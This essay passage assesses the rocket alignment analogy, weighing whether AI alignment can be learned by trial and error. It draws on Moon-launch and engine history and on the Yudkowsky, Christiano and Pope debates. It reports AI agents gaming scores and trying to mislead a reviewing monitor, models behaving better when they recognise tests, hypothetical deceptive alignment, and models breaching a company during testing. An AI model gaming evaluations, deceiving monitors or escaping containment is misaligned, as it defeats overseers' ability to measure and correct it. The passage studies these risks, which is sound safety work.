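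Landing gently took even more attempts. Luna 9 succeeded in February 1966, after eleven Soviet failures. The commenter is right that Apollo 11 was the first attempt to land people, but Apollo 8 and Apollo 10 had already carried crews into orbit around the Moon.

These launches also provide a rough check on Beth's 85% estimate for a thoroughly solid proposal in the best conditions. No part of rocketry was more solid than the theory of the path. Of the 47 probes, 27 had rockets that sent them far enough, and 20 of those reached the Moon. That is 74% of the 27, but only 43% of all 47. Her estimate is slightly too high for aiming alone and much too high for a whole mission on a new rocket.

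### The engine that nobody fully understood

The Saturn V's first stage had five F-1 engines. Each sprayed kerosene and liquid oxygen into its combustion chamber through an injector, a flat metal plate about a metre across and full of small holes. In early versions, the pressure of the burning gas sometimes started to swing violently. The programme manager, Sonny Morea, recalled in a NASA article for Apollo's fiftieth anniversary that the engine "would burn through the thrust chamber in milliseconds".

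*Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (Oefelein and Yang, 1993) reconstructs how the engineers got rid of this instability. In 44 injector tests between January 1959 and May 1960, it appeared on its own 20 times, with pressure swings well above the chamber's average pressure. In October 1962, after several more failures, the engineers started an all-out effort called Project First, which ran for four years and took up about 2,000 of the engine's 3,200 full-scale tests.

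The engineers stopped the swings with baffles, copper walls that stood about 8 cm out from the plate and divided it into 13 compartments. The idea came from an older engine that burned some of its propellant in small separate pockets and did not have the problem. The Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution* gives the number of injector designs tested as 210, which looks like 14 injector patterns multiplied by 15 baffle layouts. Oefelein and Yang list only about thirty combinations, and one of them accounts for 1,307 tests. The engineers soon settled on a promising design and kept changing its details.

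An engine could run smoothly by chance, so engineers tested its stability by setting off a small bomb inside it while it was running. The final charge held less than a gram of powder, but it briefly changed the pressure in the chamber by about 100% of its normal value. In a stable engine, the disturbance died away. Between 1967 and 1973, 65 of these engines flew on 13 Saturn Vs without any instability.

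Experiments guided the engineers' trial and error. They built a thin slice of a combustion chamber with transparent walls so that they could watch the fuel burn, and they tried ideas on a smaller engine, where they learned that larger fuel holes helped and that no injector was stable without baffles. These experiments gave them rules of thumb, but they never had a theory from which they could calculate a safe design. Almost thirty years later, Oefelein and Yang wrote that engineers still lacked knowledge of the basic mechanisms and that full-scale tests remained their most reliable source of information.

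Beth tells Alfonso that an idea may work if you can reason rigorously about why it should, but that with anything less "it definitely won't work in real life". She probably doesn't mean this about every part of a rocket, a claim to which the F-1 engine is a counterexample. In the dialogue on MIRI's website, she grants that a rocket's internal plumbing will never have a compact mathematical description, and her estimate of roughly 0% is for proposals to steer to the Moon.

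Still, the F-1 engine shows how much Beth's rule depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a half-understood idea has a 5% chance of working. One attempt will almost certainly fail, and Beth would be nearly right to call the chance zero. But if there are fifty independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is 92%. The F-1's engineers could make far more than fifty. When a test failed, they lost an engine on a test stand, but they had instruments on it, and they could trigger the fault deliberately to check whether a change had fixed it. Someone who has one rocket and has never seen a flight to the Moon is in the situation Beth describes.

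### Fuels and materials

*An extended rocket alignment analogy* (2022) gives more examples of theory and tinkering working together. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, worked out early in the twentieth century that gunpowder held too little energy, and he proposed liquid hydrogen and oxygen instead. Chemical theory helped his successors decide what to try, but they still had to test which mixtures would lift a rocket without exploding. One candidate, tetranitromethane, tended to explode and blow off fingers. Chemists also spent years on liquids that contained fuel and oxidiser in the same molecule, but mostly gave them up because the powerful ones exploded at random.

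The essay then considers what someone who wanted to reach the Moon should have worked on in earlier periods. In 1930, Newton's mechanics and most of the materials science were in place, but anything specific to rockets was at an early stage. In 1800, a sensible person might have guessed that astronomy, chemistry and better materials would all be useful. It would have been equally mistaken to criticize chemists for not working on the Moon and to stop the theoretical work on orbits. In 1400, almost everything was missing, including the habit of systematic research.

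The essay cites heat-resistant tiles and carbon panels, but these belong to the Space Shuttle, which first flew in 1981 and never went to the Moon. Apollo's heat shield charred and wore away instead. Readers also complained that they couldn't tell what the fuels and tiles were supposed to stand for in AI, and one understood the analogy less after reading the essay. The history is still useful because it shows that nobody in 1800 could have said which research was "rocket alignment" and which was unrelated chemistry, a problem that Soares's division of labour can hide.

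### Alchemy and the steam engine

Machine-learning researchers argued in December 2017 about whether trial and error was enough in their own field. Ali Rahimi, who worked at Google, received an award at the field's main conference and used his speech to compare machine learning to alchemy. He said that alchemists made real advances in metalworking, dyes and glass but also believed many false things. He thought that methods nobody understood were fine for sharing photos but not good enough for health care or anything that could influence an election. He asked for simple experiments and simple theorems that would explain why the methods worked.

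Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Facebook, disagreed strongly. He replied that engineers had almost always built things before anyone had a theory of them, as when the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He also warned that researchers had once neglected neural networks for over a decade because the theory was poor, even though the networks worked.

LeCun is right about the dates. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the first real theory of such engines in 1824. But Newcomen's engine relied on some earlier science. Steam condensed inside it, leaving a partial vacuum, and the weight of the atmosphere pushed the piston down. Evangelista Torricelli and Otto von Guericke had shown in the 1640s and 1650s that air has weight and that a vacuum can be made to do work.

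Carnot's theory then let engineers calculate the most work an engine could get from its heat, which more tinkering could not have shown them. An engine that takes in heat at 100 °C and gives it off at 30 °C can turn at most 19% of the heat into work, however well someone builds it. To do better, it has to take in heat at a higher temperature. Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's theory when he designed his engine in the 1890s.

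A bad steam engine is still useful, and this matters more for the comparison than who came first. Newcomen's engine wasted about 99% of the heat in its coal, but it pumped water, so its owners kept it running and other people improved it. A Moon rocket that is 1% too slow never arrives, so it is of very little use to someone who wants to land there. It can still produce scientific results, as Pioneer 3 did when it discovered a second belt of radiation around the Earth before falling back from 102,000 km.

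### What had to come first

Engineers did not need a full theory to develop the engines, the fuels, the baffles or the dampers that stopped the first Soviet rockets from shaking apart. In each case they combined some established science with many tests, and they often understood the result only later or not at all. This supports the first half of Soares's picture, that people can build very powerful machines without understanding them well.

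It is hard to see how trial and error alone could have found the routes that some missions took around the Moon. In October 1959, Luna 3 flew past the Moon's south pole so that the Moon's gravity would bend its course northwards and bring it back within range of Soviet radio stations. Ten years later, Apollo 11's departure burn put the crew on a course that would have taken them around the Moon and back to Earth even if their engine had never fired again. The return left even less room for error, because the capsule had to enter the atmosphere at about 11 km/s within a range of angles roughly 2° wide. With enough cheap rockets and good tracking, people could probably have hit the Moon by correcting after each miss, although they would have been collecting the data for a theory as they went.

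The critic with the fire arrows was therefore wrong that building and aiming take the same work. Nobody would have discovered celestial mechanics by firing F-1 engines on a test stand. The two kinds of knowledge overlap when a builder tries to reach orbit, which requires solving the cannonball problem one way or another. Before that point, a civilisation could get quite far in rocketry and still know as little as Alfonso about where its rockets would go.

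## Can AI developers learn by trial and error?

The Soviet Union and the United States launched 47 rockets towards the Moon in just over eight years because when one missed, they lost only the rocket and could build another. Nothing in the dialogue suggests that Beth's world is different. If Google's first spaceplane misses the Moon, Google can study what went wrong and send a second.

AI developers also study what goes wrong and try again. If they can keep doing that with much more powerful systems, they may never need the theory that Beth thinks is missing.

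### A rocket that destroys the Earth

One reader of the dialogue wrote an extra scene to deal with this. Alfonso says that the first few rockets might miss, or even fall on someone, but early planes crashed too, and theory and practice improved together. Beth replies that Moon rockets are different because the first one that flies very high and misses will have enough power to destroy the Earth, the Moon and the Sun, and nobody can do anything about it after launch. When Alfonso asks why, she says a rocket probably has to keep gaining power as it climbs, so the fallout from its engines could cause worldwide destruction. Alfonso complains that the analogy is getting strained, which is fair, since real rockets don't behave this way.

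Another participant answered that the dialogue was meant only to describe the type of work that alignment needs. People had argued elsewhere that developers have to get artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people at most tasks, right on the first try. The participant mentioned the physicist Max Tegmark's comparison, in which early mistakes with fire did little damage, early mistakes with nuclear weapons could do a great deal, and early mistakes with AGI might kill everyone.

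The reader who wrote the scene still thought the dialogue left out the main reason for MIRI's work. Beth calls her problem the most urgent because it will take the longest to solve, but that makes it urgent only if something bad happens when the solution comes late.

The reviewer who complained in 2020 about a stacked deck imagined how the argument might continue. A sceptic proposes building systems slightly cleverer than people, behind security that only a far cleverer system could break, and learning from how they behave. A defender of MIRI replies that Yudkowsky has already tested such security. He played an AI locked in a computer that could only exchange text with a human guard, and twice persuaded the guard to let him out. This is weak evidence, because Yudkowsky never published the transcripts and later lost two of three further games. The defender also makes a more important point,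 that slightly clever systems may be a poor guide to extremely clever ones.

### Yudkowsky's case for a single chance

Yudkowsky set out the full argument in *AGI Ruin*, published on 5 June 2022. He calls a level of intelligence dangerous if a misaligned system operating at that level would kill everyone. He argues that developers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems beforehand, but nobody will be left to learn from a mistake at the dangerous level. He thinks "practically all of the real lethality" comes from having no second try. He expects people would find out which ideas work if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

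His standard for success is low. He would accept a powerful system with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

He also thinks developers have limited time. He expects that two years after one developer has a system that could destroy the world, five others will have one too. A careful developer therefore can't solve the problem by stopping at a weak, harmless system, because somebody else will go further.

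Much of the essay is about why lessons from weak systems may not carry over to strong ones. Developers usually train a system by letting it act, scoring the result and adjusting the system. They can't do this with actions that would kill them, so they have to train at a safe level and hope that the good behaviour persists at a dangerous one. Yudkowsky expects the change between the two levels to be drastic, because a more intelligent system has options that a weaker one never had to consider. A weak system has no realistic chance of overpowering its developers, so nobody can observe what it would do if it had one. Developers can stage a toy version and train against bad behaviour there, but he predicts that this would only produce patches that fail in a much smarter system.

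Some problems may also appear too late. A system could learn to behave well only so that its developers leave it alone. Yudkowsky guesses that this kind of deception comes about midway in the order in which alignment problems naturally appear. If so, about half of the problems will first appear in systems that can already deceive the people testing them.

The consequences depend heavily on that fraction. Suppose a powerful system has six potentially fatal problems, and developers fix all the ones they see in weaker systems but miss the rest. If each problem independently has a 99% chance of showing up early, the developers have a 94% chance of catching all six. If each has a 90% chance, their chance of catching all six drops to about half. With Yudkowsky's guess of one half, it is less than 2%. Nobody knows the real number of problems or how early they appear, and developers can sometimes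 provoke a problem before it would arise naturally. Yudkowsky grants that this would help if developers correctly guessed every problem in advance, which he considers hard.

### What Christiano accepted and denied

Paul Christiano, who had helped with the early work on tiling agents and advised Open Philanthropy on its review of MIRI, replied two weeks later in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but says they can learn from experiments and failures before then. He accuses Yudkowsky of often sliding from the first claim to the claim that they can't.

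He points out that researchers already have toy models of alignment failures, and standards they can't yet meet for understanding a model's internals. They can work on both as scientists normally would. He also disagrees that deception hides the other problems permanently. Researchers can study deception in weaker systems, and if they solve it, they can see whatever it was concealing, while the other problems hardly matter if they fail.

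Christiano doesn't expect a drastic change between training and use either. Developers train their systems continuously as the systems become more intelligent, so each new system has to behave well only a little beyond the range already tested. He compares this to animal breeding. He thinks that if the friendliest and cleverest people of each generation carefully bred humans for friendliness, the method might eventually fail, but only far beyond present human abilities.

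Christiano is still not optimistic. People usually settle technical disputes by seeing what fails, but he thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment. Nothing would then force them to solve it until it was too late, so they would have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning. In his view, having only one critical try makes the problem somewhat harder for scientists but vastly harder for institutions. He also says no current alignment plan is very likely to work without a lot of revision, so having little time to revise would be a serious problem.

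The disagreement depends largely on the size of the last step, from the strongest system that developers can safely study to the first one that could kill them. One writer who reassessed Yudkowsky's essay in 2026 argued that methods only have to carry over from each version to the next, not from GPT-3 straight to GPT-5.4. The writer added that no sudden leap in ability had appeared, even though AI systems were already doing much of the work of AI research. A critic replied that success with small steps doesn't help if the system eventually notices that its goals conflict with its developers' and that it can get away with acting on them. He compared this to living with a burglar who gets smarter every time you improve the locks. The record so far favours Christiano on how gradual progress has been. But both he and Yudkowsky would expect the early steps to go reasonably well, so a run of survivable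 failures doesn't show which of them is right.

### Failures you can survive

On 20 April 2023, SpaceX's Starship rocket flew for the first time. Its two stages failed to separate, and the rocket spun out of control and destroyed itself in the air. Whitman Cobb (2023), a professor of strategy and security studies, explained why SpaceX could still regard the launch as a "successful failure". NASA spent more than ten years developing its own Moon rocket before the first launch. SpaceX instead flies early, finds out what breaks and fixes it for the next flight, which is faster but can mean losing more rockets. In November, SpaceX tried a new way of separating the stages, firing the upper stage's engines seconds before the two parted. According to National Geographic, this worked on its first real attempt, although the booster then exploded on the way down.

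After the first explosion, Yudkowsky commented that someone whose most powerful rocket doesn't reach orbit and land safely on its first flight may be great at running a rocket company, but is "not qualified to run an AGI company". He added that no other human is qualified either. Many readers took this as an attack on Elon Musk or SpaceX. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, objected that Musk's plans didn't depend on getting the launch right the first time. The investor Paul Graham said the risks in the two cases were totally different. Yudkowsky conceded he had written the comment badly. He agreed that SpaceX shouldn't have tried for a perfect first flight, and said his point was that AI developers will have to get it right the first time.

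Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *The Rocket Alignment Problem, Part 2*, used the episode to separate the two kinds of failure. The explosion damaged property and hurt nobody, so SpaceX could repair the launch pad and try again. The case for AI being different rests on four claims, which he attributes to Yudkowsky:

1. Some AI system will be the first that is capable of wiping out humanity.
2. Aligning it will be importantly different from aligning earlier systems.
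3. Whatever its developers do to align it will either work or fail.
4. If it fails, it is too late to try again.

If any of these is false, the problem becomes much easier. Christiano challenges the second with his argument about gradual training. Mowshowitz also considers a way around the fourth, in which people already have well-aligned systems nearly as powerful as the one that goes wrong and use them to stop it.

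He believes that tests on weaker systems can show that an alignment method won't work on a powerful one, but can't show that it will. That is strictly true, and the engineers who fitted a curve to low rocket flights would have seen it fail at 11.1 km/s. But tests can still provide evidence that a method will work. If it has held up across a wide range of system sizes, and researchers understand why, they have more reason to trust it than if they had tried it once.

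One commenter thought people were confusing being unable to experiment with being unable to retry after a failure. A company that had to get a giant rocket right on its first flight would still test engines, tanks and smaller rockets. If that made the project 10% more expensive, it would be manageable, and even doubling the cost would leave it far from hopeless. Another commenter compared the situation to a trapeze artist who performs without a net and can't use a fall as practice. The artist can practise the same act above a net first. AI developers can practise on weaker systems, but they don't know how similar the stronger ones will be.

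### The developers' case for gradual release

The largest AI companies release their systems in stages and say this helps make them safe. In March 2025, OpenAI explained that it had once imagined AGI arriving in a single leap, which would require developers to treat weak systems with much more caution than they seemed to need. It now expected a series of steadily more useful systems, so developers could learn from each one how to make the next one safe.

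This works as long as the company can change or withdraw what it has released. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, delayed a model that people could download and run themselves. He explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*). Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. OpenAI released such a model the following month, after more tests. Altman made much the same distinction as Mowshowitz, although the harm he had in mind was far smaller than human extinction.

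OpenAI's work on preventing cyberattacks is an example of this method. In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity, and it reports strengthening its safeguards "with each successive launch" since then. For GPT-5.6 it added classifiers that look for signs of abuse in the model's internal activity. In August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it gave access to a limited set of organisations first and restricted the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

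The method's weakness is that companies have to judge for themselves when to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused some of its work days after its rival Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough to carry on. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

A gradual release also doesn't protect against what a system does before it is released. In July 2026 OpenAI's models breached the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has since deactivated an unreleased model involved in the breach and begun to isolate its test environments more strictly. OpenAI could learn from this failure because everyone survived it. But the breach happened during testing, which developers rely on to contain dangerous behaviour.

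### Ten failures and 1,601 attempts

The strongest recent evidence for trial and error comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the job of fixing ten known faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success without doing what the user wants).

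Five agents at a time worked on one fault for up to 48 hours. Each read the existing research, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and used it to train a small model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five standard tests, and the agents used the scores to decide what to try next.

For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the new method had closed. They combined the results using a geometric mean, so that a method could not succeed by doing well on one test and neglecting the rest. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three tests, for example, would score 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%. If it made no progress on one of them, it would score zero. Chen and colleagues also barred the agents from copying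 the behaviour of a stronger model or training on the benchmarks, and rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

The agents reduced all ten faults. According to Anthropic's summary, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they mostly still worked in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents had only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over.

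Twenty-eight safety researchers also proposed methods, with up to eight hours for each idea. On all seven faults they worked on, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison isn't quite fair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score and the agents could pick the best of about 150 attempts. But the result is good evidence for trial and error. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap by testing and revising, while the human proposals closed an average of 20%.

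The agents didn't need a theory of minds to get these results. They mostly started from published techniques and kept whatever raised the score, much as the F-1 engineers did with their baffles. The results are evidence that researchers can learn something about alignment by experiment.

Another experiment is closer to the problem that worries Yudkowsky. Chen and colleagues had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours and closed 65% of the gap. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%. So a weaker system can improve a stronger one, at least when the two are close in capability. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on a common capability index, and Opus 4.8 scores 158. The early version had also received some alignment-related training before the experiment.

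The agents could always check a score to see whether a change had helped. Developers can't get such a score for a fault that nobody has noticed, or one too rare to measure. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about three times in a thousand. At that rate, a million uses a day could still produce 3,000 failures. Harder faults may appear only when a system works on its own for days, and each attempt to fix one would also take days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment might therefore improve more slowly than capability. The Anthropic edition of their study is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the term "well-characterized" in the other edition describes the result better.

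Some of the agents also cheated. A monitor found 39 cases in 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In other cases, agents imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault, and none affected the reported results. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but it warns that future models might not reveal them.

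### Systems that recognise a test

Trial and error depends on tests that show how a system will behave in ordinary use. In September 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI published a study of training meant to stop models from acting covertly, for instance by hiding from users that they had broken a rule. The training reduced covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% across a wide range of tests. But the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being evaluated, and the researchers found that believing this made them behave better. In one experimental training run, the rate of such statements rose from 2% to 20.6%.

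If a model acts covertly in 5% of situations that it takes to be real and never in those that it recognises as tests, its measured rate of covert action depends on how many tests it recognises. The measured rate is 4.9% if it recognises 2% of the tests, 4.0% if it recognises 20.6%, and 0.25% if it recognises 95%. From the first case to the last, developers would see a roughly twentyfold improvement although the model's behaviour outside the tests hadn't changed. At the level of recognition in the study, tests are still quite informative. The upward trend in recognition is more worrying than the level, although it comes from a single run, and researchers can count only the awareness that a model puts into words.

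OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at respecting security boundaries and staying within what its users have authorised. But it may be harder to check. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that the model is harder to monitor, because its written reasoning is less useful for detecting what it is doing, and that this matters more as companies give models more freedom to act.

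Tests can also mislead when the model stays the same but the setting changes. Anthropic reports that teams of AI agents find more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do. Testing only single agents would have missed this.

### Powerful systems without a theory

Claim A was that people can build a powerful machine by experiment without the theory they would need to aim it. Experience with AI supports this. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explains that Astra's "critical" rating means it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected computer systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had to test the model to learn that it might be this capable, and even then could say only that it could not rule it out. Its engineers knew how to make a more capable system, but they had no theory that would let them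 predict what it could do, let alone what it would try to do.

In the rocket analogy, a theory of how to aim rockets exists and the builders need it. The evidence from AI shows only that systems can become more capable without such a theory. Developers already use examples, feedback and repeated tests to direct their systems well enough for most everyday work, so they are better placed than engineers whose rockets all miss. They may be more like the early steam-engine builders, who built working machines without a good explanation of why they worked.

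### Work that people can't check

The steering part of the analogy implies that developers can't count on noticing and correcting a misdirected system once it is powerful. Chen and colleagues didn't test this, because they studied faults where people already knew what the right behaviour looked like, a choice they made partly for safety. If flawed human judgement decides what counts as success on a task, an automated researcher could make serious mistakes that nobody notices.

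In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to find ways of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This was a stand-in for the harder problem of humans supervising a system smarter than themselves. The agents did better than human researchers. But the experimenters could check the results because they understood the tasks that both models were doing. With a truly superhuman system, nobody would have the correct answers to check its work against.

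Christiano thinks people could still check a great deal, because in almost every field it is much easier to verify an answer than to find one. You may have to try many candidates to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but once someone gives you 83 and 97, you can check them with one multiplication. If alignment research is like this, people could use an AI system's ideas even if they could never have produced those ideas themselves.

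Yudkowsky doubts that this works for plans that act on the whole world. If you could foresee every effect of a system's plan, he argues, the system would be much weaker than you in that field. He compares such a plan to an air conditioner design shown to people in the thirteenth century, who could study the drawings and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws they haven't discovered.

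People can test a refrigerator without understanding how it works, by switching it on and feeling the cold air. But they can miss effects that nobody thinks to test for. Around 1930, manufacturers began to replace the poisonous gases in refrigerators with chlorofluorocarbons, which were safer in every way that people knew to check. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to limit them in 1987, and the ozone layer is now recovering. People could correct this mistake through experience because the damage was slow and mostly reversible, and because nothing about the refrigerators was designed to hide their effects.

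## Does the comparison with rockets show that alignment is hard?

The engineers behind the first 47 Moon launches knew the law of gravity, but more than half of their probes never reached the Moon. A problem can be hard even when the theory is known. From 2017 on, Soares and Yudkowsky made this point about AI too, often using rockets. The 2015 essay and the 2018 dialogue are about ignorance, because nobody in the story knows how to aim. The later comparisons are about difficult work and the consequences of mistakes, and they would apply even if MIRI had found the theory it was looking for.

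### Airplanes, probes and attackers

Soares made three such comparisons in a 2017 talk at Google, and the Future of Life Institute has published a transcript. He offered them only as supporting reasons for thinking alignment is difficult. His main reason was that he had worked on its problems and found them difficult.

A far larger share of rockets explode than of airplanes crash, he said, even though rocket and airplane engineering may both look like materials science and aerodynamics. A rocket passes through a wider range of temperatures and pressures more quickly and carries more explosive material, so a small fault is more likely to destroy it. He expected advanced AI to be similarly sensitive to small faults. A minor flaw can lead to deception once a system's model of the world includes that its developers act on their beliefs and that its own behaviour affects those beliefs.

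Soares is right that rockets are fragile. The Falcon 9, one of the most reliable ever built, failed two or three times in its first 500 launches, depending on how you count, while airliners have a fatal crash about once in every few million flights. But rockets are fragile because about nine-tenths of their weight at launch is propellant, which leaves little for strong metal. The comparison gives no similar reason for AI to be fragile, so it adds no support to Soares's point about deception.

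He also compared advanced AI with a space probe. He described how NASA has three teams write the same program separately, and the probe acts on the majority answer. If each program independently errs in 1% of cases, the majority is wrong in only about 0.03%. Makers of phone apps don't do this because they can release a fix the next day. Engineers can fix a probe's software too, but only while its antenna, receiver and update code all work.

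The voting method works less well when the programs tend to fail on the same inputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program and found that this happened far more often than chance would explain. When developers use one AI system to check another, the two may also fail on the same inputs if they were trained on similar data.

Soares's last comparison was with computer security. If a program has twelve weaknesses, none of them serious alone, there are 4,095 ways to combine one or more of them. An attacker can search for a combination that breaks the program, even one that would never come up by accident. Soares argued that any system that searches hard for a high score will likewise find strange solutions that nobody expected, like the genetic algorithm that built a radio when its designers wanted an oscillator. He did not want researchers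 to try to outwit a hostile AI, which he called a losing game.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of catastrophe at about 5%, rejected the comparison with security in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He argued that a defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. In his view, a training method that produces a well-behaved system 99% of the time stays that reliable, because nothing in the training process is trying to defeat it. People did trick chatbots into breaking their rules, but the chatbots weren't trying to make that happen.

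Pope is right that training is not an opponent, but a 99% chance of success is less comforting if each failure is fatal, since fifty such systems would all turn out well only about 60% of the time. Later evidence also weakens his point about chatbots. Some of the AI agents that Chen and colleagues ran in 2026 tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans, with no hostile user involved.

### Twice as high, on half the fuel

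Pope was replying to Yudkowsky's appearance on the podcast *Bankless* in early 2023. Yudkowsky said he was certainly wrong about something, but added that someone building a rocket for the first time would be surprised if their mistake made it go "twice as high, on half the fuel" and steer more easily than they had feared.

Pope objected that Yudkowsky is a bystander listing reasons why the rocket will crash, not one of its builders. If a builder is wrong about part of the design, a good flight becomes less likely, but if the bystander is wrong about how rockets work, a good flight is more likely than he claimed.

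Another listener understood the remark differently, as meaning that a critic can be wrong about a particular fault and still be right that the rocket will crash, because there are many ways to crash and few to land safely.

Both points can be true. Suppose the fault that the critic warns about has an 80% chance of being real and fatal, and faults that nobody has noticed would destroy the rocket 90% of the time. The rocket then has a 2% chance of success. If the critic's fault turns out to be imaginary, the chance rises to 10%, which is still low. Now suppose unnoticed faults cause failure only 43% of the time, which is the share of the 47 Moon launches in which the rocket failed to send its probe far enough. Ruling out the critic's fault then raises the chance of success from about 11% to 57%. Pope is therefore right that ruling out the fault improves the odds, but the size of the improvement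 depends on how often such projects fail for reasons nobody has mentioned. That rate can be estimated from past launches for rockets, but not for superhuman AI, which has no track record.

One commenter on Pope's essay thought that it is common to be too pessimistic about how hard a problem is. To predict how hard a rocket will be to build, you list the problems and try to think of solutions. You may foresee that the heat of re-entry will destroy the ship but not that somebody will invent a better heat shield, which makes your forecast too pessimistic.

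Another participant answered that Yudkowsky was making a narrower claim, that it would be unusual for builders to solve a problem by accident without noticing. Edison would hardly have chosen tungsten for his light bulbs without thinking hard about filaments, and the change to tungsten took decades. The commenter replied that this explained the rocket example but not Yudkowsky's use of it, since he had been talking about the difficulty of the whole problem. The participant defending Yudkowsky partly agreed, and wished Yudkowsky had said whether he meant experts in making AI systems capable or experts in getting them to do what people want.

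Some machine learning methods have worked better than researchers predicted. Statistical theory once led them to expect that very large networks would memorise their training data and learn nothing more general, but they were wrong. Yudkowsky himself misjudged another case. In an exchange with Christiano, he wrote that complicated alignment schemes would work on the first try only in a world where generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake images and another tries to spot them, had done so too. According to their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, they did work on the first try, in less than a day.

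Yudkowsky had picked this test himself, so it fairly counts against his sense of how hard machine learning is. It is weaker evidence about alignment, because Goodfellow could look at the images and see whether his method worked.

Yudkowsky's remark is a good warning to developers who expect their own mistakes to cancel out, but it gives no reason to trust a pessimist's forecast over an optimist's.

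### Doubling the fuel tanks

Pope also thinks machine learning is too unlike rocketry for the comparison to help. Developers can double the size of a model or the amount of training data, change nothing else, and usually get something that works. A rocket with doubled fuel tanks would explode. Developers can swap neighbouring layers of a network with little loss, or join parts of two models without retraining them, but nobody could weld the top half of one rocket to the bottom half of another. Developers can also train one copy of a model on a task, record how its weights changed, and add those changes to another copy to give it the same skill.

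A reader replied that the analogy was about alignment, not capability. If you double one of the quantities used for navigation, the rocket will miss. For example, a rocket fired at 22.2 km/s instead of 11.1 would reach the Moon's distance in about five and a half hours, when the Moon would still be at least 37° short of the meeting point. Most of Pope's examples show only that a network keeps working after a change, but a system can work very well while pursuing the wrong goal.

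This reply addresses only part of Pope's case. Developers can also subtract the recorded changes to make a model worse at a task, which gives them a crude way to weaken behaviour they dislike. Pope expects new training methods to be compatible with existing alignment methods, as most earlier ones had been. The reader also made an exception for rockets with good error correction, and an ally of Pope's answered that training provides this by correcting a model as it learns.

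So Pope's objection weakens only part of the comparison. AI models are much less fragile than rockets, which undermines Soares's argument from explosions, but this doesn't settle how precisely developers have to aim them.

### How big is the target?

In a version of the analogy that circulated in 2024, building AGI is like building a Saturn V that has to carry all of humanity to the Moon and back, and if the builders don't know what they are doing, everyone on board will die. The speaker added that the Moon is small compared with the rest of the sky, so nobody hits it by default, and asked to see the plan for hitting it.

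It is fair to ask that of someone who assumes things will go well. But a small target is hard to hit only if you can't aim, and all nine Apollo crews who set out for the Moon either entered its orbit or flew around it.

Other people doubt that the target is small. One reader of the Saturn V remark thought alignment was an easier target than a working Moon rocket, because AI systems and their values can survive many more mistakes. A commenter on Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) suggested that models get a large and well-specified concept of goodness from the enormous amount of human writing they first learn from, and that developers can then refer to that concept in ordinary language when they train a model to behave well. The commenter had at first found this idea crazy but thought it worked remarkably well.

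Yudkowsky imagines all possible minds as a giant sphere, with humanity in a tiny part of it. Pope finds this picture misleading because developers use a few similar training methods on much the same human text, rather than picking minds at random from the sphere. Their models are therefore likely to resemble one another, and people, more than the picture suggests. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million adjustable numbers by varying only 40 quantities.

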